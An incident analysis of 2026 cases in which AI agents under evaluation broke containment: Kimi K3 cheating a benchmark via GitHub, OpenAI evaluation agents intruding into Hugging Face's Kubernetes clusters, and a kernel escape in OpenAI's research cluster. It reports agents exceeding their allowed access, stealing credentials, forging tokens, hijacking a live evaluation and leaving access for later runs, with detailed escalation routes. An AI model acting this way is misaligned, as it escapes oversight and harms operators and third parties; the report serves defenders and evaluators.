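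By September, Anthropic had identified a fourth incident. All four occurred in evaluations built by the same partner. Anthropic then searched a much larger set of transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first search flagged. It found no further cases of similar or greater severity. As with OpenAI's shared mirror, one weakness in common infrastructure affected several otherwise separate tests.

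The UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so there was no misconfiguration to correct. When a task needs the internet, the operator can limit the model to approved sites and, where possible, to read-only access. This reduces the risk but does not remove it, as the misuse of OpenAI's web cache showed.

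Frontier Security, an American start-up, was evaluating Kimi K3 when the model went online, copied the benchmark's answers from GitHub and read them from its own disk. The model "did not hack anyone", according to The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026). The incident caused a public dispute over both the model's behaviour and the test's configuration, which Ticong (2026) describes in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*. Frontier Security blamed the model's lack of guardrails, while UK AISI blamed the tester's settings, according to Callahan's *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark* (2026).

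Both explanations can be true, since the settings made the behaviour possible and the model chose to cheat. The settings matter more to the tester. An evaluation is partly a test of whether a model will misbehave, so its containment cannot depend on the model behaving well. A firewall outside the test machine that blocks all traffic by default would have stopped Kimi K3 from copying the answers and kept Claude away from real companies. A tester can check such a firewall before each evaluation by trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox. That check would have exposed the open connection in Anthropic's tests, but OpenAI's sandbox would have passed it, because direct connections were blocked and the way out was through the mirror.

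## Hugging Face's production clusters, 11 to 13 July 2026

The agents had an internet connection through OpenAI's package mirror and a base in the container at Modal when they targeted Hugging Face. On 11 July 2026 they uploaded malicious datasets that made Hugging Face's processing software reveal its own files and then run the agents' code in a production pod. According to OpenAI, they went from running code in that pod to administrative and host-level access across several Kubernetes clusters in under 13 hours.

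Hugging Face and OpenAI investigated with different evidence. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from logs in the Modal container and compared them with its own platform logs, according to the summary of its 27 July report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). OpenAI examined the transcripts of its evaluation runs and hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings. Hugging Face therefore describes a single agent, while OpenAI distinguishes many agents in separate runs. OpenAI could better identify which agent took each action, although Hugging Face had better evidence of what happened on its own machines.

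The table combines the two accounts. Some of Hugging Face's times come from *Every credential was a read* (2026), an analysis of the timeline by Delinea, which sells identity security.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July, 04:38 | A pod reveals its environment variables, including credentials | OpenAI |
| 11 July, 16:07 | First confirmed command in a pod | OpenAI |
| 11 July, 19:53 | A privileged pod gives the agent node root | noze |
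| 11 July, 19:59 | The agent logs in to an internal database | Delinea |
| 11 July, 20:23–21:32 | The agent reads the cluster's Secrets | Delinea |
| 11 July, 21:23 | A compromised node joins the private network | noze |
| 11 July, 22:43 | The agent gains cluster-admin rights on more than one cluster | noze |
| 12 July, 22:59 | The Modal container joins the private network | OpenAI |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download private source code | OpenAI |
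| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action | noze |

Based on these times, the agent had cluster-admin rights about six and a half hours after the first confirmed command. 44% of the recorded actions took place on Saturday, 11 July.

### The pod: credentials beside untrusted files

The first pod was one of many workers that process the datasets customers upload. Its environment variables included cloud storage keys and an internal database password, so an outsider could obtain these through a flaw that let them read the worker's files, without running any code. Within half an hour, other agents had access to live credentials.

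Hugging Face's dataset software accepted only web addresses on an approved list. According to Delinea, this blocked an earlier attempt to make a worker contact the instance metadata service. The list did not cover files on the worker's own disk.

Hugging Face had not separated the program that opened strangers' files from the credentials for its systems. METR's platform has such a separation between its runner and its sandboxes. If a pod without credentials had opened each dataset and passed on only the converted result, the same flaw would have exposed little of use to an attacker.

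Eleven and a half hours after the first leak, the agents went from reading files to running commands. They eventually ran code on 41 workers. Each worker gave them another service account token and another chance to reach the node it ran on.

### The node: a storage plug-in that could create pods

Code in the workers could contact the instance metadata service and get the machine's temporary cloud credentials. As in Wiz's 2024 test, no rule blocked this, and the credentials let the agent identify itself to the cluster as the node.

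The agent used the node's identity to get a more powerful one. The storage plug-in in Hugging Face's cluster, which connects pods to their storage, ran in pods with its own service accounts. Acting as the node, the agent asked the API server for new tokens for the plug-in, as a kubelet does for the pods it runs. According to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, the agent received tokens valid for 24 hours.

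The plug-in's role allowed it to create pods anywhere in the cluster. The agents may have known this in advance, since OpenAI reports that they studied the plug-in's source code and permissions at 15:17, 50 minutes before the first confirmed command. At 19:53 the agent used the role to start a privileged pod with the node's files attached. No admission rule rejected the pod, and it gave the agent root on the node.

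The agent then spread its software across eleven nodes and set it up to restart itself. Deleting the pods would not have removed the agent. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised nodes.

Either a narrower role or an admission rule against privileged pods could have stopped the agent from creating this pod. The role may be harder to narrow if the plug-in needs to start helper pods. Storage plug-ins usually run as privileged pods, so their namespace has to allow such pods. An operator can let the plug-in create helpers only in a separate namespace, where admission control rejects privileged pods.

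OpenAI describes the last step to root differently. In its account, an agent requested a token, used access to a kubelet to enter a privileged workload, and then reached the host. If that workload was already running, an admission rule about new pods would not have helped. Hugging Face would have needed narrower permissions for the kubelet's interface, or a network rule that blocked ordinary pods from reaching it. Some agents may have used one route and some the other.

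### The agent whose requests failed

Another agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, took the same kind of credential from the node hosting a different worker but gained much less access with it. The agent could read the records of that node and its pod, but the API server refused its requests for wider listings and for Secrets.

Those refusals are the expected result of Kubernetes' node authorization, which lets a kubelet read only the Secrets of its own pods. The agent probably tried to list Secrets or to read ones that belonged to pods on other nodes.

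The successful agent got around these limits by requesting a token for a pod on its node, which nodes may do for the pods they host, and then using that pod's wider permissions. OpenAI does not report that the GPT-5.6 Sol agent tried this. The request might well have succeeded if a copy of the storage plug-in was running on that agent's node.

The two agents may also have been in different clusters. OpenAI mentions workers in four cloud regions, and their settings may not have been identical. But the published details can explain the different outcomes even if neither cluster was better configured.

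The refusals show that the limits on node credentials worked in a real intrusion, but not that they confined the intruder to one node. An intruder with a node's credential could also take the identity of any pod on that node, and one storage plug-in with permission to create pods across the cluster was enough to get around those limits.

Kubernetes' newer limit on token audiences would probably not have stopped the successful agent either, as trackr.live argues. Almost every pod already has a token intended for the API server, so the limit would have permitted that audience on the node. It also does not restrict what the pod's role allows.

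### Kubernetes Secrets: 136 keys in one object

Between 20:23 and 21:32 on 11 July, the agent read the cluster's Secrets. One production Secret contained 136 keys, and Delinea quotes Hugging Face as saying that everything the agent did afterwards "descends from it". The Secret included a key for joining the company's private network and a credential for its cluster access broker.

Encrypting the stored Secrets was no defence here, because the API server decrypts them for every caller whose role permits reading them.

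Hugging Face reports that the agent already had node root and the plug-in's tokens when it read the Secrets. OpenAI reports that agents found a private key for source code in a production Secret at 19:32, 21 minutes before Hugging Face says the agent gained node root. If both times are right, a token alone was enough to read at least one Secret, and better protection of the node would not have prevented that.

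Putting 136 keys in one Secret also meant that any account that needed one key could read all of them, because Kubernetes grants access to whole Secrets rather than individual entries. Even if a pod uses only one key, the kubelet on its node fetches the whole Secret, and an intruder with root on that node can get every key.

Splitting the object into 136 Secrets would have helped only if Hugging Face had also written roles that named the Secrets each account needed. An account with permission to read every Secret could still have collected them all with a few more requests.

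The Secrets also contained a private key for signing identity tokens. The agent could use the key to create its own tokens, which services could not distinguish from real ones by their signatures.

A key management service can create signatures without releasing the private key, so an intruder could not copy it. But trackr.live points out that an intruder who controls a program with unrestricted permission to request signatures can still get false tokens signed. It recommends a small signing service that checks who each token is for, what it permits and how long it lasts. Hugging Face replaced the stolen key after the intrusion. After a key is replaced, each service that checks tokens may still accept those signed with the old key until it refreshes its stored copy of the public keys.

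### The database: a password without an expiry date

The agent logged in to the dataset service's internal database at 19:59, six minutes after it gained node root. It used the static password from the worker's environment, which had leaked more than 15 hours earlier.

The agents probably didn't need root on the node to read the database. OpenAI describes a program that agents ran on compromised workers, which returned a limited set of database results as soon as it started. The workers normally used the database, so they could reach it and had the password.

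The delay suggests that a network restriction gave some protection. The agents had the password at 04:38 but could not use it until they had code running inside the cluster, because the Modal container had no direct path in. A password that expired within a few hours would have been useless by then, although an agent that controlled a worker could have taken its replacement.

A separate database account for each worker, limited to the records it needed, would have reduced what the agent could read and helped investigators trace the queries. Hugging Face found no sign in the database's audit log that the agent had written anything, and no sign of bulk extraction in its own network records. The published accounts do not specify whether the password allowed writing, so the agent may have been able to change records but chosen not to.

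Agents later obtained production database credentials from other Secrets and searched for the addresses of Hugging Face's main database cluster. Neither company reports that the agents got into it.

### The cluster access broker: one credential for many clusters

Hugging Face used an access broker for connections to its Kubernetes clusters. The broker relied on a connector with one credential that worked on many clusters. Hugging Face had also mistakenly put the connector's identity in system:masters, a built-in Kubernetes group. The API server skips role checks for members of this group, so they have cluster-admin rights that an administrator cannot reduce by editing roles.

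The broker answered a single request with its full list of clusters, including their addresses and certificates. OpenAI counts about 54 destinations on the list. According to trackr.live, the stolen credential gave the agent cluster-admin rights on two clusters within one second.

The agent got full control of every cluster where it could use the stolen credential, because Hugging Face had neither separate credentials for each cluster nor a role with few permissions. Separate credentials alone would have limited the agent to full control of one cluster, while a restricted role alone would have left it with minor access to many. A broker that showed each client only the clusters it was supposed to use would have made the others harder to find.

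The two companies also differ on how the agent got the broker's credential. As Delinea reads Hugging Face's timeline, the credential was in the 136-key Secret, which the agent read using root access on the node and the plug-in's tokens. OpenAI says an agent read the credential shortly before midnight, using a compromised worker's service account token.

If OpenAI means the worker's own account, this step required neither node root nor the storage plug-in, because the worker, a pod that processed strangers' datasets, had permission to read a credential for administering clusters. To prevent this, Hugging Face would have had to remove the worker's permission to read the Secret. Blocking the metadata service would not have prevented it.

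### The private network: a key that admitted new devices

Hugging Face connected its internal systems through a mesh VPN, a private network that lets approved devices communicate over encrypted links from any location. The VPN key in the 136-key Secret let its holder add devices to this network. On 11 July the agent used it to enrol a compromised node. The next evening, agents enrolled the container at Modal.

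Before it joined the VPN, the container had no direct network path to Hugging Face's clusters. The VPN put it on the same network as internal systems, so a firewall that blocked traffic from the public internet no longer kept it out. OpenAI says the VPN connection also let agents bypass the network restrictions on Hugging Face's source code.

The key carried a label for automated build machines, and the network's rules gave every device with that label the same access. The security company AuthMind lists 22 machines that such a device could reach, including gateways to other parts of the network and connectors to the source code service. Build automation may need some of these connections, but a key that gives them to any new device is dangerous to leave in a cluster's Secrets.

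Hugging Face could have required proof that a new device was one of its own build machines, or issued single-use keys. Delinea reports that the agent enrolled devices 181 times, while noze describes 181 devices that the agent reached. If Delinea's account is right, a single-use key would have prevented every enrolment after the first. A limit on enrolments, or an alert when they rose suddenly, would also have exposed the activity.

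After joining the network, the agents still needed credentials for the services they found, but they had already taken many of these from the Secrets.

### Source code: write access that changed no product

The stolen credentials included one for a GitHub App, an identity that lets software act on source code stored at GitHub. This credential gave access to read and write files and open pull requests (proposed code changes) in a small number of Hugging Face's internal repositories. Agents used it and the VPN to download four private repositories early on 13 July.

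According to OpenAI, agents also modified a private repository, opened a draft pull request and triggered an automated build that sent a signal over the network. The pull request could have given them access to far more systems, because other companies install Hugging Face's software. Nobody merged the change, and it did not reach a release or a production system. The accounts do not specify who closed the pull request and deleted its branch.

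According to trackr.live, one control that worked was a policy on what the build system could execute, which stopped malicious edits to the build scripts. The policy worked even when the request came from an approved GitHub App, which a control that only checked the app's identity would have accepted. Hugging Face also compared its published container images and packages with their expected fingerprints and found them unchanged.

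The GitHub App still had more authority than reading code requires. If its normal work needed write access, Hugging Face could have required a person to approve changes before any automated build ran them. That would also have prevented the signal OpenAI describes.

### Where the companies' accounts differ

| Question | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| How many nodes did agents take over? | Root on one node, then software running across eleven | Root on at least one |
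| What rights did the broker's credential give? | Cluster-admin on two clusters within a second, and access to most others | An administrator's read-only view of one cluster |
| What did agents read with forged identity tokens? | Only the agent's own private datasets | A private file in a user's account |
| Did agents change source code? | No unauthorized commits, branches or build changes found | A modified repository and a draft pull request, later closed |

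Hugging Face counted eleven nodes on which the agent's software ran, but the accounts do not say whether every copy had root access. OpenAI could confirm root access only on "at least one" node. The agent therefore had root on between one and eleven nodes, but a defender would have to treat all eleven as compromised. The count of 41 workers does not narrow that range, because several workers can share a node.

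Hugging Face's account of the clusters mainly describes what the stolen credential permitted, while OpenAI's describes what it could confirm an agent did with it. A credential in system:masters allows changes to a cluster, even if the agent used it only to look. OpenAI also reports that agents did more than read. Early on 12 July an agent created a privileged pod in a connected cluster for sandboxes, and another created a pod in a second connected cluster.

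Hugging Face's description is the better guide to how much was at risk. Neither company gives the exact number of clusters that agents entered. The broker advertised 54 destinations, but that list doesn't show where the credential worked, so it can't be used as that count.

The more important disagreement is about how the forged tokens were used. Delinea reports that Hugging Face saw them used only on the agent's own datasets. OpenAI later reported that an agent used a forged token on 12 July to download a 731 MB private CyberGym file from a user's account. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, so its version is probably more complete. The file may well be part of the customer data Hugging Face lists as accessed. If so, the known amount of data taken is unchanged, but the stolen signing key did more harm than Hugging Face had seen.

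The statements about source code are compatible if Hugging Face's review describes the repositories after someone had deleted the branch. "No unauthorized changes" would then mean that none remained, even if agents had made some earlier.

The starting time is uncertain too. Delinea dates the reading of a worker's service account token to 10:10 on 11 July, almost six hours before OpenAI's first confirmed command. By Delinea's timing, the agent took about twelve and a half hours to gain cluster-admin rights. No outside investigator has published a forensic report that settles these points, and both companies have an interest in how serious the intrusion appears.

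### What the agents took

According to Hugging Face's summary, quoted by Schneier, the agent opened only five customer datasets, whose names and contents point to ExploitGym or CyberGym. The only customer records it read were technical data about searches on the dataset service. Hugging Face found no effect on other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages.

OpenAI reports that, besides the 731 MB download, agents took a 16 MB private CyberGym archive and read ten protected rows from a dataset for evaluating models. It also reports that another agent copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one, where other people could have read them. OpenAI does not identify these datasets, so it is unclear whether they are all among Hugging Face's five.

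Hugging Face's own losses were broader. Agents copied the four repositories and entered an internal storage area belonging to one of the company's bots. They also collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts, source code, the company's messaging platform and dozens of outside services.

Damage to customers was limited partly because the agents were searching for material that would help them pass a benchmark. Cluster-admin rights would have allowed much more destructive actions. Delinea says that whenever the agent sent a potentially destructive command to the cloud provider, it used a setting that tests whether the command is allowed without carrying it out. An intruder seeking money or disruption might not have done so. The untouched systems are therefore weaker evidence of good defences than the refused node requests or the blocked build scripts, where a control stopped something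 an agent had tried.

Several of Hugging Face's security systems detected the intrusion, but according to trackr.live, the detection system did not raise the alert's priority or call the staff on duty. The recorded activity ended on Monday, after the security team cut off network access. Hugging Face says a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

On 20 July, OpenAI found copies of some of the stolen credentials in an account on another company's storage service, which agents had been using to hold files. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. This helped both companies realise they were investigating the same incident.

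## OpenAI's research cluster, 19 July 2026

OpenAI found those stolen credentials while investigating an intrusion into its own network. On 19 July 2026, agents in its evaluations escaped a container through a publicly known kernel flaw, gained root on the node and then obtained cluster-admin rights on a research cluster. They also obtained tokens for a cloud secrets manager, a cloud identity service and a build system. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the cluster supported the company's virtual machine environments, and the intrusion did not affect customer data or products. OpenAI also says it did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier.

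Almost everything known about that day comes from OpenAI. The outside review by METR and Redwood Research stopped at 13 July, and the advisers hired to check OpenAI's findings worked for OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, observes that OpenAI's report is less technical than Hugging Face's, which includes code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems. Outsiders therefore have little means of checking the order of events, which OpenAI itself has described inconsistently.

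### The published times

The times below come from the timeline at the end of OpenAI's technical report.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---:|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual identity-related requests linked to the package mirror's roles | – |
| 14:43 | Agents steal build-system tokens and read 956 secrets from the secrets manager | 2 h 40 min |
| 15:59 | Agents gain root on a node that hosts the mirror | 3 h 56 min |
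| 16:35 | Agents create a privileged pod | 4 h 32 min |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account on the mirror | 4 h 45 min |
| 17:11 | Someone deletes pods and storage volumes that agents had created | 5 h 8 min |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the evaluation | 5 h 34 min |

The agents gained node root 1 hour 16 minutes after the 14:43 entry on the 956 secrets and created the privileged pod 36 minutes later. The shutdown began 1 hour 2 minutes after that. Each entry has only one time, but reading hundreds of secrets and testing several credentials probably took a while, so the reading may have started well before 14:43 or continued after it.

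### The kernel flaw

The container that failed on 19 July ran the package mirror, not a sandbox. It was on a node of OpenAI's managed Kubernetes service, and agents had been able to run code on the mirror since 13 July. Ten days before the container failed, agents had gained root on the virtual machine beneath a sandbox, but outbound controls still blocked them there. The mirror's node was part of OpenAI's own infrastructure and was connected to other parts of it.

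The flaw was in the part of the Linux kernel that handles network traffic. Red Hat's security bulletin *RHSB-2026-009 IPv6 Fragmentation Container Escape* (2026) warned on 1 July that a user inside a container could exploit the flaw to escape and become root on the host. The agents recognised that their machine's kernel was vulnerable, downloaded published attack code and adapted it.

The missing control was a patched kernel. Red Hat issued its first fix on 2 July, 17 days before the escape. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, added the flaw to its vulnerability database on 4 July, and UW–Madison, an American university, says a working demonstration was published the same day. By 14 July, Red Hat had fixes for all its affected products. OpenAI does not say which version of Linux the node ran, so these dates do not prove that OpenAI had a fix available. But UW–Madison reported, in a notice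 written on or after 16 July, that most affected distributions had patches.

Patching only flaws that attackers are known to exploit would have been too slow. The American cybersecurity agency CISA added this flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 27 August, 39 days after the escape. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems* (2026) found no other reports of attackers exploiting it and suggested that the OpenAI incident may be why CISA listed it. The listing therefore can't be treated as independent confirmation of OpenAI's account.

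Operators have practical reasons to delay kernel updates, because updating usually means restarting a node and stopping or moving its jobs. Red Hat offered a temporary measure that prevents ordinary users from creating user namespaces. Many systems let them do this by default, which made the flaw easier to reach. Red Hat warned that the measure would break some application sandboxes and containers that run without root.

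Patching this flaw alone might not have been enough either. According to UW–Madison, a researcher reported a matching flaw in a related part of the kernel on 16 July, three days before the escape. If OpenAI had run the mirror in a microVM, the agents would have had to break through another boundary after taking over the kernel beneath the mirror. OpenAI ran its most exposed evaluation code in virtual machines, but the mirror accepted requests from that code and needed similar protection.

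### Whether node root came first

According to OpenAI's narrative, gaining root on the node "allowed the agents to move laterally throughout the connected environment". Staff had described the same order of events at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, in a presentation quoted at length in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). According to the presentation, agents gained root on one machine, took cloud credentials from the instance metadata service and exploited service accounts with too many permissions. The agents then collected cluster credentials, including some for Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's secrets manager, and eventually became cluster administrators.

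The timeline in OpenAI's later report has a different order. By 14:43, agents had taken build tokens from a "compromised worker filesystem" and used cloud credentials to read the 956 secrets, but the entry for gaining root on the node is at 15:59. If both times are right, the agents did not need root on that node to read the secrets.

One possible explanation is that agents already had root on another node. OpenAI calls its nodes "worker nodes", so the compromised worker may have been one of them. The 15:59 entry concerns a single machine, whose name ends in 3, and does not describe this as the first time agents gained root.

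The agents may not have needed node root to read the secrets. Code inside the mirror's container could read any credentials OpenAI had placed there, and perhaps contact the metadata service, as ordinary pods could at Hugging Face. The 12:03 alert shows that identity-related activity linked to the mirror's roles began almost four hours before the recorded escape. This timing fits either an attack from inside the container or an earlier escape that the timeline leaves out.

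The timeline may also combine two attacks. OpenAI describes a second evaluation run on 19 July, in which agents used a different unreleased model. The same part of the report covers the cluster-admin rights, the privileged pod, and the tokens for the secrets manager, identity service and build system. Agents in one run could have been reading secrets while agents in another were escaping from the mirror's container.

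The published evidence does not show which explanation is right, and more than one may be. A kernel patch would have blocked the recorded route to node root, but it might not have protected the secrets manager, because agents running code in the mirror's container might still have used its cloud credentials. OpenAI needed to restrict those credentials as well as patch the kernel.

### Keys left over from an earlier run

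The second run began with a key that agents had stolen on 13 July. The mirror signed its access tokens with this key, and the agents who stole it used it to make themselves administrators. On 19 July, agents found an encrypted copy of the key, the means to decrypt it, and code for forging tokens, which earlier agents had left in a part of the mirror that anyone could read without logging in. The key still worked six days after the theft, and the mirror accepted the new administrator token.

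OpenAI notes that the agents did not need to keep hidden software running on the mirror, because they could create a new administrator credential at any time. The second run used a different model from the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Ending the first set of runs and testing another model would not have removed the access, because the files were still there.

Replacing the signing key would have invalidated the forged tokens, but OpenAI would first have had to notice the theft. Two other controls would not have required noticing it. Requiring a login to read the mirror's stored files would have made the leftover files harder to find, although agents with a valid login might still have reached them. Creating a new mirror for each evaluation, with its own signing key, would have removed the files and made the old key useless.

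According to OpenAI, the agents' access to the mirror also let them reach the managed Kubernetes service. The company does not identify the credential that connected the two. Administrator rights on a package server should not normally give any control over the cluster it runs on. If the mirror had run in a separate cluster, with a service account and cloud role limited to serving packages, taking control of it would have given the agents much less access.

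### What the 956 secrets could open

The 956 secrets were entries in a cloud secrets manager, not Kubernetes Secrets. The total is a poor measure of the damage because an entry may give access to a test database or control of a whole network. OpenAI names only a few entries, including some whose theft could undermine the response to the intrusion.

Two of the named entries were the mirror's master key and join key. In Artifactory, the master key protects other stored credentials, and the join key lets the product's components trust one another. Someone who copied these keys may be able to regain access after an administrator changes the ordinary passwords, so a rebuilt mirror needs new keys as well as new software. It would have been safer for the secrets manager to release these keys only to the mirror, and not to an identity that agents could use to read secrets in bulk.

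Agents also read sensor credentials for OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool. Sensors are programs that collect information on individual machines and send it to the monitoring service. OpenAI does not specify what the credentials permitted. An intruder might have been able to send false reports if the credentials only allowed a sensor to submit data, or to stop the tool from detecting activity if they also allowed changes to settings. OpenAI does not report that agents did either.

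According to the timeline, OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool raised the alert at 12:03, and agents were reading its sensor credentials by 14:43. Responders were relying on a system whose credentials the intruders had. A similar problem arose in the cyber range where an attacking agent found the defender's administrator credentials on a shared machine.

Security credentials are safer in a separate store that build jobs and research services have no permission to read. Each sensor can also have its own credential, which permits only submitting data from one machine. Then a theft from one store would not expose the whole monitoring system, and responders could replace the stolen credential without disconnecting every sensor.

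The build-system tokens carried a different kind of authority, because a build system turns source code into running software and its tokens may let someone change what a company installs on its machines. OpenAI says agents tested how far their credentials reached on the identity service and on infrastructure-as-code, which sets up cloud systems from files that a program applies automatically. An intruder who can change those files may be able to make the company's automation grant further access.

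The agents took the build tokens from a worker's files, so having the tokens expire at the end of each build job would have helped. A build system can also run on machines that host neither sandboxes nor services that sandboxes use. The main control for the identity service is to prevent a build job from creating identities or giving itself new permissions. An identity service can grant access to many other systems, so a token that can change the service is more dangerous than one that can only read a secret.

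The secrets manager could also have limited bulk reading. For example, if a build job normally needed five entries, the secrets manager could have suspended the job's access after it read 20 different ones. The agents would then have obtained about 2% of the 956 entries. This limit would not have protected the most valuable entries if the agents had read them first, so narrow permissions would still have been necessary.

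### The privileged pod and the copied disk

At 16:35, agents used tokens belonging to Kubernetes controllers to create a privileged pod. Controllers are programs that keep a cluster in its intended state, for example by replacing failed pods, and some can create pods in any namespace. OpenAI says agents obtained the tokens through a compromised identity associated with Kubernetes Secrets. At Hugging Face, an agent similarly used a node's identity to request tokens for a storage plug-in.

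The two cases call for similar controls. OpenAI could have barred the compromised identity from issuing tokens for controllers, or used an admission rule to reject the privileged pod. An intruder with cluster-admin rights could usually remove the admission rule, unless the API server loaded it from its own disk.

The agents tried to use the pod to read a copy of a node's disk. The first attempt failed, but a second pod succeeded shortly afterwards. An intruder who can copy a machine's disk and attach the copy elsewhere may be able to read its files without gaining root on that machine. Patching the node's kernel does not prevent this. In the cloud account, an administrator can deny research identities permission to copy node disks or to use the keys that encrypt them.

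Kubernetes keeps pods' Secrets in memory, but a copied disk might still contain the kubelet's credential, passwords in configuration files or build tokens like those the agents had already found. Programs that keep short-lived credentials only in memory would leave less on the disk for an intruder to read.

Someone, probably the agents, deleted the agents' pods and storage volumes at 17:11. The timeline does not identify who did it, but the responders' first listed action came 26 minutes later. Deleting a pod can destroy evidence that exists only inside it. An audit log kept outside the cluster can still record who created the pod and which token they used, provided that intruders lack permission to change it.

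### Public load balancers

Agents also used the stolen credentials to create public load balancers in OpenAI's cloud. A load balancer receives network connections at one address and distributes them among the machines behind it. If the address is public, internet traffic can reach machines that previously accepted only internal traffic. OpenAI says these load balancers potentially exposed a limited part of its container service's infrastructure.

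A public load balancer could have let outsiders attack internal services. These services may have weak defences if their operators assumed that strangers could never reach them, as SAP's did in 2024. The load balancer could also have given the agents another way to return after losing access through the mirror. A firewall that blocks outbound connections does not address these risks, because the traffic arrives from outside.

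The cloud's network controls could not act as a second limit, because the agents had also obtained credentials that could change the cloud network. OpenAI could have prevented this with a rule, set at a higher level of the cloud account, barring research identities from creating public load balancers. The rule would have worked only if the agents' credentials could not alter it. OpenAI applied controls against internet-facing load balancers on 20 July.

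Kubernetes can often also request a load balancer from the cloud provider, using the provider's credentials on behalf of someone with access to the cluster. An operator therefore has to apply the restriction to requests from the cluster as well as to those made directly in the cloud account.

### Control of a live evaluation

While agents were expanding their access to the infrastructure, one agent took control of the test it had been given. At 16:50 it replaced a helper program's session and confirmed that it had root inside its assigned target container. Ten minutes later it replaced the programs that accepted connections to the target. OpenAI says other agents were connecting to these programs.

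At 17:34, three minutes before responders began the shutdown, an agent captured a flag by exploiting a memory error in the target software. OpenAI describes this as solving the intended challenge. But an evaluator could not assume that results from the affected targets were valid, because an agent controlled what other agents were connecting to. An evaluator can check such results by repeating each successful attack against a clean copy of the target on a machine that agents cannot reach. Amazon takes a similar precaution by grading programming tasks in a second pod.

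### The response

The alert came at 12:03 UTC on a Sunday, or 5:03 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. The company does not report when someone first examined it. The 5 hours 34 minutes before the shutdown therefore include the time taken to notice the alert, investigate it, connect it to ExploitGym and decide what to do. Forlini concludes from the report that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate over the whole incident. On 19 July, however, the tool detected the intrusion before the recorded reading of secrets, so a faster response might have prevented much of what followed.

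OpenAI also had an advantage over most companies facing an intruder, because it was running the models behind the attack. Stopping the evaluation would have cut the agents off from the model that chose their next actions, even if some of their programs kept running. For most of the day, OpenAI could have done this without first working out how the agents had got in.

OpenAI has since adopted a rule that staff are expected to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts from its monitoring of models' reasoning, unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If someone had received the 12:03 alert at once and applied this rule, they would have paused the activity by 12:33. That is 2 hours 10 minutes before the entry on the 956 secrets and nearly three and a half hours before the one on node root. If the alert had been false, the pause would have interrupted an evaluation.

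In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six pods that models had created and removed 22 administrator accounts from the mirror. They also disabled 311 of its repositories, which agents had used to exchange messages. The account that an agent had created at 16:48 existed for 8 hours 7 minutes, until 00:55. Removing accounts could not have kept the agents out while the stolen signing key still worked, because they could have forged another administrator token with it.

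OpenAI reinstalled the nodes it knew agents had compromised and began a full rebuild of the cluster, the managed Kubernetes environment, the relational database and the storage systems. This was reasonable because agents had gained cluster-admin rights, and responders may not find every change an intruder has made. Rebuilding did not invalidate the secrets agents had already copied, so those had to be replaced separately.

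On 20 July, OpenAI took emergency measures. It blocked ExploitGym, cut the research containers' outbound access and required a microVM for every research workload. It also blocked access to the mirror, which it later removed from the container service. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all workloads using the family of internal research models and locked down the models' weights, the files that contain what a model has learned. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack and of models derived from it. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more version from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic.

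## GPU training clusters: fast networks, shared storage and schedulers

The model weights that OpenAI locked down in July 2026 are the main product of a training cluster. Training clusters also depend on much more trust between nodes than sandboxes do, because a large training job runs on many nodes at once when the model does not fit in one machine's memory. A sandbox usually runs one small task and has no reason to contact its neighbours.

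In each training step, every GPU does part of the calculation and the nodes exchange their results. The nodes read the same training data from shared storage and periodically save a checkpoint, which contains the weights and whatever else the job needs to resume after a failure. An operator can't isolate these nodes from one another without stopping the job, so the security boundary has to go around the whole job. An intruder with root on one node therefore starts with trusted connections to all the others in the job.

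This trust extends to the software that connects containers to GPUs, the network between the nodes, the scheduler that gives them work and the storage they share. Attackers or researchers have exploited the container software and the scheduler. Flaws in NVIDIA's container software allowed a container escape, while the ShadowRay attacks on the scheduling framework Ray started from an exposed interface and needed no escape. There is no public incident of an intruder moving from node to node across the fast network between GPUs, so that risk is inferred from the network's design.

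### GPU container software

To use a GPU, a container needs devices and driver files from the node, which the NVIDIA Container Toolkit supplies. According to Wiz, the container runtime calls an NVIDIA program on the host while the container is starting. That program has high privileges and runs before all the container's restrictions are in place. It also handles files from the container image, so whoever made the image can influence it.

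Researchers have found four serious flaws in the Toolkit since 2024. The flaws also affected the GPU Operator, NVIDIA's package for installing the Toolkit and drivers across a Kubernetes cluster.

| Flaw | Disclosed | Toolkit versions affected | GPU Operator versions affected | Toolkit version with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | Up to 1.16.1 | Up to 24.6.1 | 1.17.4, after an incomplete first fix |
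| CVE-2025-23359 | February 2025 | Up to 1.17.3 | Up to 24.9.1 | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | July 2025 | Up to 1.17.7 | Up to 25.3.0 | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | July 2026 | Up to 1.19.0 | Up to 26.3.1 | 1.19.1 |

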